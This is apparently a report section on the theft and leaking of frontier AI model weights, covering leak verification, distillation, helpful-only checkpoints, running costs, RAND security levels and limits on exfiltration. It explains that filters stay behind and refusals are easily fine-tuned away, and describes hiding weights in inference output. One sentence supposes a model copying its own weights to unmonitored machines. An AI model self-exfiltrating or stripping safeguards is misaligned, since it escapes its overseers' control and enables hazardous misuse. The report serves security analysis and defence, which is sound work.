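File size can't show whether the weights are genuine in a case like this, because a forger can choose a size that fits the claim. The size does fit here, since fourteen trillion weights at four bits each take up 7 terabytes and the scaling factors that this storage format needs account for roughly the rest. Oversized uploads are also common. When Sephyi, in *Spam*, complained about a huge novelty model on a hosting site, the model's creator replied that many people publish models with false and very large parameter counts.

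The confirmed leaks were easier to check because outsiders had something to compare them with. An engineer could match the LLaMA torrent against an official copy. Miqu's users could compare its answers with those of a hosted Mistral model, and Mensch later acknowledged the leak. With an unreleased model, outsiders have neither an official copy nor a public service to compare against.

Running the files would be a better test than inspecting them, because random numbers would produce gibberish rather than fluent text. The test would be expensive for a model as large as the one claimed, since the uploader said that just holding the weights would take about 85 specialised chips. It would also be risky, because the upload came with its own program for loading the model, and using it would mean running a stranger's code. Even fluent text would not prove that the model was the one claimed, because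 a forger could take a good open-weight model, rearrange or pad its weights, and present it as something else.

The developer can compare the files with its own records, but it has reasons to keep quiet. If it confirms a leak, everyone learns that the files are worth downloading. Sending a copyright notice has the same effect, since a company has no claim to a file of random numbers. If the developer denied false leaks one by one, people could infer from its silence that a leak was real. The public may therefore learn that a claimed leak was genuine only when somebody gets the model to work.

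### Three things that are not weight theft

News reports often describe other losses at AI companies in the language of stolen models. What they give the taker is quite different.

| What someone takes | What they then have | Do the developer's filters and monitoring apply? | Can the developer stop further use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | A model they can run and change | No | No |
| Access to a hosted model | The model's answers while the access lasts | Usually | Yes |
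| A product's source code | The program around the model | Yes, whenever that program calls the hosted model | It can block access to the model but cannot recall the code |
| A large collection of a model's answers | Training data for a model of their own | Only during collection | It can stop the collection but not use of the new model |

**Access to a hosted model.** In April 2026 an online group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that Mozilla had used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Lindner, a security expert interviewed in the article, argued that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China must already have done so.

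Lindner's inference raises a reasonable worry about how well Anthropic controlled access, but it is not evidence that anyone else got in, and it doesn't directly concern the weights. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so an intruder who gets into an account can't retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can close the account and search its records for what the intruder asked.

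Even so, a few days of access to a very capable model may do more damage than permanent possession of a weaker one. If an intruder uses the model to find a flaw in widely used software, they will still know about the flaw after the account is closed. Stolen access can therefore substitute for stolen weights when someone has a single, well-defined goal and the hosted model's safeguards do not block the request.

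On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published internal source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune (2026) put the leak at about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. An Anthropic spokesperson blamed human error in packaging a release and said the leak involved no customer data or credentials. The leak did not expose the weights of Claude, the model the tool relies on.

Claude Code runs on the user's computer but sends its requests to a model on a server. The leaked files could show a competitor how Anthropic instructs the model, which tools it provides and how it handles long tasks. That information has commercial value, and someone who already had a capable model could use the design to make it a better programming assistant. Without such a model, the code is of little use. The leak matters to weight security mainly because of what it reveals about unreleased projects,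 which gave the numbat uploader a plausible name, for instance.

**A model's answers.** The third practice is distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Alpaca, trained on the answers of an OpenAI model, was an early example. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 300 times as many examples as Alpaca used. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to members of the US Congress, and in September US agencies issued an advisory on distillation.

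Distillation copies behaviour and leaves the original weights untouched. The taker needs a base model to train, and the result is good only at the kinds of task that the collected answers cover. It is also a less efficient way to learn from a model than having its weights. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Someone who holds the weights can see all these probabilities and train a new model, the student, to match them by minimising

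− Σ p(v) · log q(v)

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary, where p(v) is the original model's probability for that token and q(v) is the student's. A customer of a hosted service usually sees only the chosen token, so the formula has to use a p of 1 for that token and 0 for all the others, which discards the original model's probabilities for the alternatives. The customer can make up for some of this by collecting more answers, but every request costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice. A thief with the weights can generate as much training data as the available hardware allows, without a provider monitoring the requests.

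Unlike stolen access, distillation lets someone who wants a model without safeguards control the student model's weights and decide whether it learns to refuse. The original developer still has some influence over what the student can do, because if the hosted model declines to answer questions about dangerous biology, those answers never enter the training data. Stolen weights offer no such protection, because the thief can remove the refusals before asking.

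### No confirmed theft of a complete frontier model

None of the confirmed cases involved a complete, current frontier model. NovelAI's generator was adapted from a public model. LLaMA and miqu, which their developers had shared with outsiders, were strong for their time, but better hosted models existed. The Fireworks intruders accessed unfinished customer models of unknown quality.

Attackers have also taken technical information from the leading companies. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal discussion forum at OpenAI the year before and taken details about the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres.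 Neither case involved a working copy of a model, but information of this kind could help a rival train its own model or help an attacker plan a later theft.

The lack of a confirmed case is good evidence that no recent frontier model is in wide public circulation. If thousands of people could download one, some of them would get it running, and its abilities would be hard to mistake for those of an ordinary open-weight model. The lack of a confirmed case is much weaker evidence that no model has been stolen privately. The public learned about NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu because somebody published the files. An intelligence service or a competitor would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret, and the victim might not know about the theft.

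The Fireworks case suggests that early reassurances can be unreliable. In October, the company had found no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models. A month later, while outside investigators were working on the case, it reported that the intruder had accessed them.

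## What does the holder of leaked or stolen weights get?

The people who downloaded LLaMA got a raw text predictor, those who downloaded miqu got a compressed chatbot, and the Fireworks intruders reached unfinished models of unknown quality. How useful a set of weights is to someone who wants an unrestricted model depends on when in training the developer saved it, which safeguards it contains, and whether the holder can afford to run the model.

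### The filters stay behind

Much of the protection on the strongest hosted models sits outside the weights, so someone who steals the weights avoids it. Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms, Claude Fable for general customers and Claude Mythos for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 states that the two have identical weights. Fable differs only in its extra safeguards, which block hazardous requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so anyone who stole its weights would also have Mythos.

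According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, these safeguards in the next version send flagged cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5 by default. A copy of Fable on a private machine would run without this rerouting.

An accident at Anthropic also showed how easily filters can be turned off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that for eleven months until April 2026, the company's biology filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse.

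A model still has its trained refusals after its weights are leaked or stolen. The Mythos 5.1 system card at one point describes the model as having no safeguards, but it also reports that the model refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. A thief would have to remove those refusals, as with any open-weight model that has had ordinary safety training.

### Five kinds of checkpoint

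The table compares five kinds of checkpoint with a tamper-resistant open model of similar general ability. It leaves out system-level safeguards because the holder avoids them in every case.

| Checkpoint | Safeguards in the weights | Work left before it is useful | Compared with a tamper-resistant open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished or base model | None, unless the developer filtered the data | Instruction training, and perhaps the rest of pretraining | Has the hazardous knowledge but is harder to use |
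| Helpful-only model | Few; some refusals may remain | Almost none | Already does what tampering tries to achieve |
| Finished product | Trained refusals | A short round of fine-tuning | Much easier to strip of its safeguards |
| Old or early-access model | Usually trained refusals, perhaps less thorough ones | As for a finished product, plus any repair of compressed files | Easy to strip, but may be the weaker model |
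| Unprotected parent of the open model | Whatever the model had before the developer added the durable safeguard | Little or none beyond removing ordinary refusals | The same model without the protection |

**An unfinished model.** EleutherAI, which hosts the Deep Ignorance models, has published checkpoints from many points in their training, and these give some idea of how much knowledge an unfinished model has. *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* reports scores for a model trained on unfiltered data, after 500 billion of its 550 billion training tokens and at the end. Between those two points, its score rose from 42.8% to 44.9% on a test of general knowledge, and from 38.3% to 43.0% on a stricter selection of the WMDP biology questions. Guessing earns 25% on both tests, so the last tenth of training supplied about a quarter of the model's knowledge of hazardous biology, as measured by the WMDP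 questions, probably because this stage was rich in scientific papers. A thief who took the earlier checkpoint would have most of the final model's knowledge, at least in a model this small.

The holder of an unfinished or base model also lacks everything that comes after pretraining. Alpaca showed in 2023 that basic instruction training costs little, but today's products go through far more training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company trains its models on large numbers of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a method of scoring the result. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than a tenth of the environments then in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to tasks a model could cheat on.

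Someone who steals only a base model gets none of these environments. The thief could train it on another chatbot's answers, as the Alpaca team did, and would soon have a model that can hold a conversation. Matching the original product on tasks that take hours or days would probably be much harder.

The holder may get an old or early-access model. Miqu was both, and its holders also had to work with quantised files. An old model is usually a smaller loss for its developer than a newer one. Anthropic uses older models to answer flagged requests, which suggests that it considers them less dangerous in the fields those requests cover, although they also have their own safeguards.

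Internal models can also be more capable than any on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had a model that appeared stronger than Mythos and did not plan to release it. According to The Next Web, Model 2 scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the company's own capability index, with wide error bars, and had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. A thief would have had a modestly more capable model than paying customers had, and Anthropic would have known less than usual about what the stolen model could do.

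### Versions that laboratories keep without refusals

A helpful-only model would be the most useful kind to a thief, and at least one leading laboratory documents making them. The Fable and Mythos card says that a helpful-only version without any safeguards exists during training. Anthropic needs this version to test what the model can do, because when a model refuses to answer questions about a pathogen, testers can't tell whether it could have answered them.

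Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for several of its tests on known biological weapons. Specialists in biological and chemical defence also red-teamed the snapshot, meaning they deliberately tried to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic also used a helpful-only variant to test whether the model could run political influence campaigns. Outside evaluators receive a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both.

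The specialists' ratings give a rough idea of how much such a checkpoint would help its holder. They scored the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The specialists used the model with web search and research tools, which a holder of the weights would have to supply. They also knew their subjects, and according to the card, users without that knowledge tended to carry the model's errors forward.

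Even the helpful-only variant sometimes refused or underperformed on a small share of hazardous biology tasks. According to the card, some of the model's faults may also be more pronounced in this variant, such as making overly optimistic plans until someone challenges them, so leaving out the refusals does not guarantee a better assistant.

OpenAI also runs models with fewer restrictions for testing. It disclosed that the models behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, one of them not yet released, had reduced cyber refusals for evaluation. OpenAI has also described outside testers running its models under reduced safeguards. Verified users can get a less restricted version, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The Next Web lists identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations among the conditions for access.

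"Reduced safeguards" can mean that the company uses the same weights with a filter turned off, as with Mythos, or that it has trained the model differently. OpenAI's disclosures are therefore good evidence that less restricted systems are in regular use, but weaker evidence about how many refusal-free checkpoints are in storage.

Sharing a hosted model with testers also creates no new copies of the weights, whereas Meta created one each time it approved a LLaMA applicant. Anthropic asks outside partners to run cyber evaluations in a sealed environment that, by default, connects only to the model's own interface. Hosted access can still fail. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that, for about two weeks, gave access to an early version of Mythos with no biology filters blocking its answers. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within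 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done with a stolen checkpoint.

For a competent thief, a stolen helpful-only model is probably not much better than the stolen product version, because ordinary refusals are so easy to remove. The helpful-only version saves its holder that step and the risk of damaging the model in the process.

### The unprotected parent

When a developer adds a durable safeguard after pretraining, the earlier, unprotected version of the model stays in the developer's storage unless someone deletes it. A person who obtains the unprotected version does not need to defeat the safeguard. That version has the same knowledge and abilities as the released model, without the safeguard's side effects.

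The parent model in the TAR experiments described earlier was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already published. Anyone who wanted the hazardous knowledge that TAR suppressed could download Meta's version, which also did better on other subjects. This didn't matter for testing the method, but a company that relied on TAR to release a dangerous model would have to guard the parent as closely as if it had never released anything. Otherwise an attacker could steal the parent if that were easier than tampering with the released model.

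A developer can filter training data without producing an earlier version of the model that lacks this safeguard. Training starts from random weights, so if the developer removes the hazardous text from the data for every training stage, no checkpoint has learned from it. A developer who filters only the midtraining data still has earlier checkpoints that learned from unfiltered web text.

A developer might also train an unfiltered model to measure how much filtering reduces general ability, or to serve customers with legitimate needs. Anthropic, for example, relaxes its biology safeguards for verified life scientists, who would get less from a model that had never learned the subject.

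O'Brien and colleagues trained and published an unfiltered comparison model for *Deep Ignorance*. EleutherAI offers it alongside 17 variants with filtering or other interventions. On the stricter biology test, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the most heavily filtered model 35.4%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%. The two models were much closer on general knowledge, at 44.9% and 43.2%. A person who wants the missing biology can therefore download the unfiltered model, without any of the 10,000 fine-tuning steps that the filtered models resisted.

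The collection also includes a model with a safeguard added afterwards. The team made it by training the unfiltered baseline with two methods that disrupt its processing of hazardous text. This version scored 27.4% on the stricter biology test, close to what guessing would score. Someone who has the weights of the unfiltered baseline can use that model instead, which scored 43.0%, without any training data or expertise.

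Publishing the unfiltered baseline probably did very little harm. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the models passed 50% on the standard biology questions, and they describe the models as less capable than other open ones. The models don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves. The release also helped research, since Rosati and colleagues needed both the filtered and the unfiltered checkpoints to show that numerical form affects how fast a model relearns.

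O'Brien and colleagues were more careful with the text they had filtered out, which they withheld. The documents came from a public collection of web pages, so outsiders can still get them but would have to pick them out themselves.

A developer of a much stronger model could not copy this practice safely. Publishing the unfiltered version would make the protection on the filtered one pointless, and even an unpublished copy could be stolen. The developer could instead measure how much filtering reduces performance in small models and never train an unfiltered model at full size, but would then have to assume that the result holds for the larger model.

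### What it costs to run the files

The main obstacle to running a large model is memory. The amount needed for the weights is roughly

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 32.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Running it also takes memory for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for each token of the conversation so far. The cache stores two sets of 8,192 numbers in each of 80 layers, at two bytes per number, or about 2.6 megabytes per token. A conversation that reaches the model's limit of 2,048 tokens therefore adds about 5.4 gigabytes.

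Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has a trillion parameters, and any other model that size needs about the same memory for its weights. Rental prices for data-centre chips vary by provider and change quickly. The table assumes a round $3 per chip per hour, which is within the range that smaller cloud companies charged in late 2025. The totals rise or fall in proportion to this price.

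| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Rented chips that can hold it | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 16 | 130 GB | Two with 80 GB each | $6 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 4 | 32.5 GB | One with 80 GB | $3 |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion parameters | 8 | 1,000 GB | Eight with 141 GB each | $24 |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion parameters | 4 | 500 GB | Eight with 80 GB each | $24 or less |

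An individual could rent enough hardware to run a trillion-parameter model for under $600 a day, or could buy the hardware. In November 2025 Awni Hannun, a researcher at Apple, ran a later version of Kimi K2 at 4 bits on two high-memory desktop computers. It produced about 15 tokens per second, fast enough to read along with. It can run at this speed because Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token. The computers have to hold all trillion parameters in memory, but they do less arithmetic per token than the largest LLaMA needs.

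Frontier models may be considerably larger. At the same price, the 85 chips for the supposed "numbat" checkpoint would cost about $6,100 a day. A company or a criminal group could pay that for a while, but most hobbyists could not.

Changing a model takes more memory than running it. Ordinary full fine-tuning stores about 16 bytes for every parameter: the weight itself, the direction in which to adjust it, a more precise copy of the weight, and two running averages. That comes to just over 1,000 gigabytes for the largest LLaMA and 16,000 for a trillion-parameter model, which would fill more than a hundred of the 141-gigabyte chips. A thief can use much less memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. In May 2023, Tim Dettmers and colleagues used a method of this kind, called QLoRA, to fine-tune the largest LLaMA on a single 48-gigabyte chip. Removing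 refusals from a stolen product would therefore take somewhat more hardware than running it, but far less than full fine-tuning.

For ordinary questions, stealing a model makes little economic sense. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 writes. If one person runs a stolen trillion-parameter model on the $24-an-hour server and it writes 50 tokens per second, it produces 180,000 tokens an hour, at $133 per million. To match Anthropic's price, the server would have to write about 167 tokens per second without a break, which is feasible only if it handles several requests at once. The comparison is rough because the two models may differ in size and it ignores the charge for reading prompts. Still, the holder of stolen weights mostly pays for things the developer does not sell, such as answers to forbidden questions, privacy from the developer's monitoring and the freedom to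 retrain the model.

### Who benefits from a public leak or a private theft

Anyone who can meet these costs can use publicly leaked weights, and users can share the work. One person compresses the files, another fine-tunes them, and thousands more use the result without knowing how to do either, as happened with LLaMA. After a private theft, the thief has to do all of this alone, and only the thief and anyone they supply have the model. An amateur who wants an unrestricted chatbot therefore gains nothing if an intelligence service steals the weights and keeps them to itself.

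Whether a thief would pass the weights on depends on the motive. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, goes through the main possibilities. It gives no evidence about real thieves, but most of its reasoning is sensible.

A thief might keep the model, remove its safety training and use it to help with weapons development or mass surveillance. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing a model before its release if it greatly speeds up AI research, and imagines a country that is behind in AI using such a model to make its own researchers progress five times as fast. That would take a great many chips, since one copy on one server does the work of only a few assistants. Banerjee expects less value from studying the files, which show the model's design but little about how its developer trained it. A thief who keeps the model for any of these purposes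 has good reason to hide the theft, because the developer would tighten its security if it found out.

The holder could try to sell the weights. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay $100 million or more, but doubts they are worth that much if open models are only a couple of months behind. O'Brien and colleagues put the typical gap at six to twelve months in 2025. Either way, the buyer is paying for a temporary lead. The seller would also struggle to prove that the files are genuine without handing over something valuable. The seller could not stop the buyer from reselling them, and each sale makes a public leak more likely.

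Offering the stolen model as a paid online service looks even less attractive. Banerjee points out that a thief would struggle to compete with the original developer on price, since large providers run their models more cheaply. The developer might also recognise its model by training in a secret passphrase that triggers a particular response, then trying the phrase on suspicious services. A criminal service could still charge a premium for answers that lawful companies refuse to give, but it would compete with open-weight models that anyone can strip of their refusals.

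Activists who believe that AI should be open might publish stolen weights on principle. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do so, because exposing the theft would damage its diplomatic relations. Individuals who already had access seem to have leaked LLaMA and miqu, and neither leaker is known to have made money from it. This suggests that the attackers most capable of stealing a frontier model may be the least inclined to publish it. But a state's own employees or contractors could still leak the weights, just as the developer's could.

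Banerjee also lists the possibility that a model copies its own weights to machines where nobody monitors it. It would need the same memory and chips to run there as anyone who stole the weights.

### How a stolen model ages

A stolen model stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft, while developers keep releasing better ones. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 when Anthropic released it in September 2026 would have had the company's best public model for about ten weeks. Anthropic then released version 5.2, which raised the score on one difficult programming test from 32.4% to 49.1% and on a set of real freelance projects from 17.9% to 41.3%. Version 5.2 was also a fifth cheaper, while the thief would still have had to pay to run the older model.

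The thief can keep a stolen model up to date to some extent. The training data for Fable 5.1 ends in June 2026, but a search tool can supply later facts, and fine-tuning can add new skills. The thief cannot easily copy the large programme of further training that produces the next version. An intruder with lasting access to the developer's systems could steal that version too, so continued access is more valuable than any one set of files.

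A stolen model's danger declines with age more for some uses than for others. In computer security, defenders with newer models can find and repair many of the flaws the stolen model would have found. Its advantage therefore shrinks with each new release, except against systems whose owners never install the repairs. Age does not reduce the danger in the same way for biological or chemical weapons, because the science behind a known weapon does not change. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. If so, a stolen copy could still give that help years later.

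## How hard is it to steal an unreleased frontier model?

A leading AI company can probably protect its weights from amateurs and most criminals, but probably not from a major intelligence service that made stealing them a top priority. No leading company clearly promises that it could stop such a service. For attackers between those extremes, the difficulty depends largely on how many people and machines can access the weights and how fast data can leave those machines.

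Most discussion of the problem uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND. The study is based on interviews with 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies.

### Five kinds of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels (SL), each meant to stop attackers with the same OC number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a follow-up on protecting research know-how, kept the same categories.

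| Category | Rough size of one operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hackers, or stronger groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
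| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

These budgets define the categories and are not estimates of what a theft would cost, but they do show how theft compares with training. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, so a full OC3 budget is about 1% of that and a full OC4 budget about 13%. A state that already has the hackers and tools pays much less than the full amount for one more operation. A successful theft is therefore far cheaper than training a comparable model, the route Tamirisa and colleagues had in mind when they limited the budget of TAR's attackers.

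A security level describes how a system is likely to fare against one operation. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a defence had a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent attempts, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). No state is likely to aim all its operations at one company, but repeated attempts make a breach more likely than the security level suggests.

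### Nine families of attack

RAND lists 38 methods, grouped into nine categories, that could help an attacker reach the weights. Four of the categories cover ordinary computer intrusion, which includes running unauthorised code, obtaining someone's credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for example through a less secure copy of the weights. Another covers weaknesses specific to AI software. The other four are eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

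A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten backup. Nevo and colleagues say that one exploitable method is usually enough to compromise an organisation, so they recommend gathering all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems.

Some methods are probably feasible only for states, and RAND counts eight of these in one passage and about a dozen in another. The experts agreed much more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can do. RAND suspects that its scores are too low for the strongest attackers. Several national security specialists said that the great majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public.

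### What each level requires

SL1 requires little more than using commercial security products sensibly. At SL2 the company keeps weights only on servers, never on employees' own devices, and pays outsiders to test its defences. Neither level is meant to stop insiders.

SL3 is the first level that is. Authorised staff work with the weights through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and the company runs a programme to detect insider threats. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, so an attacker who gets through one still faces the other. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight.

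At SL4, security teams no longer rely on software alone for the most important protections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. At SL5, the company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except when the model is serving customers, and restricts suppliers so tightly that it may have to make much of its own software and hardware.

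In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install. They thought companies could take most of the simpler steps, such as reducing the number of people with access, within about a year, but companies had not yet done so comprehensively.

The two highest levels are the least certain. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with authorised access fell to the low tens, but others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The levels are a useful common vocabulary, but nobody has shown by experiment that a company at SL4 can keep out an intelligence agency.

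### Progress towards the highest level

RAND has since become more optimistic about protecting finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 data centers that run such models, and concludes that developers could build these centers now with proven technology. The design includes one-way data links and components mathematically proven correct. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry. RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would suit a model used by a few government staff, but not one that researchers retrain every week or that millions of customers use.

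Training is harder to protect because it involves more people, more software and constant change. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a preliminary design that covers training. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. In their design, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building and run only software the company has tested and signed. The enclaves sit inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world.

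Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best model would earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers. A company could isolate such a model much more thoroughly than a public product. But they do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Their rules also forbid direct network links between enclaves, so the company would have to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives, which might make training across several sites impractical.

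### What the developers say they protect against

No one certifies companies against RAND's security levels, so outsiders have to estimate which level a company meets. The 2026 article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, able to disrupt attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders but not by nation-states. The companies' own documents are broadly consistent with this estimate, though some companies promise less security.

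Anthropic is the most specific about the limits of its security. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard requires a model to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" who try to steal the weights.

Anthropic's standard excludes states that target the company specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable abilities. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied the standard to a released model, it amended a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to also exclude "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working for a state. A sophisticated insider is someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

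This exclusion makes ASL-3 narrower than SL3 in one important respect. RAND's OC3 category includes a senior research team member who turns against the company, and that person could easily count as a sophisticated insider under Anthropic's definition.

Anthropic has since reorganised its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 (2026) combines recommendations for the whole industry with a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of which outside reviewers examine. When it introduced version 3, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement about SL5 as a reason it might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone.

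OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each published a framework in 2025. The table sets their commitments beside Anthropic's from the same year.

| Developer and date | What it says about theft | Attackers outside the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Strong protection against non-state attackers | States that target it, the strongest non-state groups, sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
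| OpenAI, April 2025 | A list of security controls for models with "High" capability | Unclear, because it sets no level of attacker that the controls must stop |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommends about SL2 for its first weapons and cyber thresholds, and SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research | At SL2, insiders and major criminal groups; at SL3, capable states |
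| Meta, February 2025 | Restricted access and protection against hacking for high-risk models | Unclear, for the same reason as OpenAI |
| xAI, August 2025 | Protection against a motivated non-state attacker | States |

A government cannot find out from these documents whether a particular model is safe from foreign intelligence services. A company may do more than it promises, and it has good reason not to publish every detail of its defences.

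### Limiting the data that can leave

Weights are large, which gives defenders an advantage they lack when protecting a password or a research idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an idea can leak in a short conversation, while a company can gather weights in one place and guard them. It can also restrict how fast data leaves that place. The time needed to send a file is

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

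A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per weight is one terabyte, which takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second. At the slower speed, the 7.7 terabytes of the supposed "numbat" checkpoint would take almost two years.

A slower theft gives defenders more chances to notice it. If they have a 5% chance of detecting the transfer each day, a thief who needs one day escapes notice 95% of the time, but one who needs 93 days escapes less than 1% of the time (0.95⁹³). Newer models may also have overtaken the stolen one by the time a very slow theft is complete.

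Thiergart and colleagues propose enforcing the limit on outgoing data in hardware, so that it holds even if an undetected intruder controls the software. This works only if the model is much larger than the legitimate answers that have to leave. Compression reduces the amount of data a thief has to move (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*), so defenders cannot base the limit on the full size of the files.

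The limit is much easier to apply to an unreleased model than to a popular product. A token of English text is about four bytes, so one megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second each. That might be enough for a research team, but a service with a million simultaneous conversations would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that speed an attacker could extract a terabyte in under an hour and a half. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits, with some thinking them extremely useful and cheap and others thinking them ineffective and very disruptive.

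For models served to the public, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking replies in case an intruder who controls a server is hiding pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text. A language model picks each token partly at random, but a computer can repeat nearly the same choices if it knows the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. A separate, trusted server can therefore recompute a reply and flag tokens that the model would have been very unlikely to choose.

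Small differences between chips prevent a perfect match, so some data can still be hidden in the traffic. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model undetected from a service that sends out about one terabyte a day would take more than 200 days, instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, tested models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, so a developer would still have to show that the method works on a frontier system.

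Limits on outgoing data don't stop a person from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive, so they have to be combined with physical searches and rules against handling the hardware alone.

### Partners, customers and staff

Every extra place that holds the weights gives an attacker another target. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon and Google, and OpenAI also relies on other companies' data centres. The people who maintain the machines there do not work for the developer, but some may be able to reach hardware that processes its weights.

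Critics have asked whether Anthropic's standard covers such people. They argued that most readers would take "insiders" to mean the company's own employees and perhaps its contractors, and that if the standard excluded data-centre staff by classing them as sophisticated insiders, it would leave out hundreds of people with the opportunity to steal the weights. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. A critic replied that hardly anyone there would be authorised, and that the relevant number was how many people could reach the machines that process the weights.

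Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by hiding the weights from whoever operates the machine. The experts in RAND's study overwhelmingly supported it. However, Thiergart and colleagues report that some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor, and that commercial designs are not intended to withstand physical attacks.

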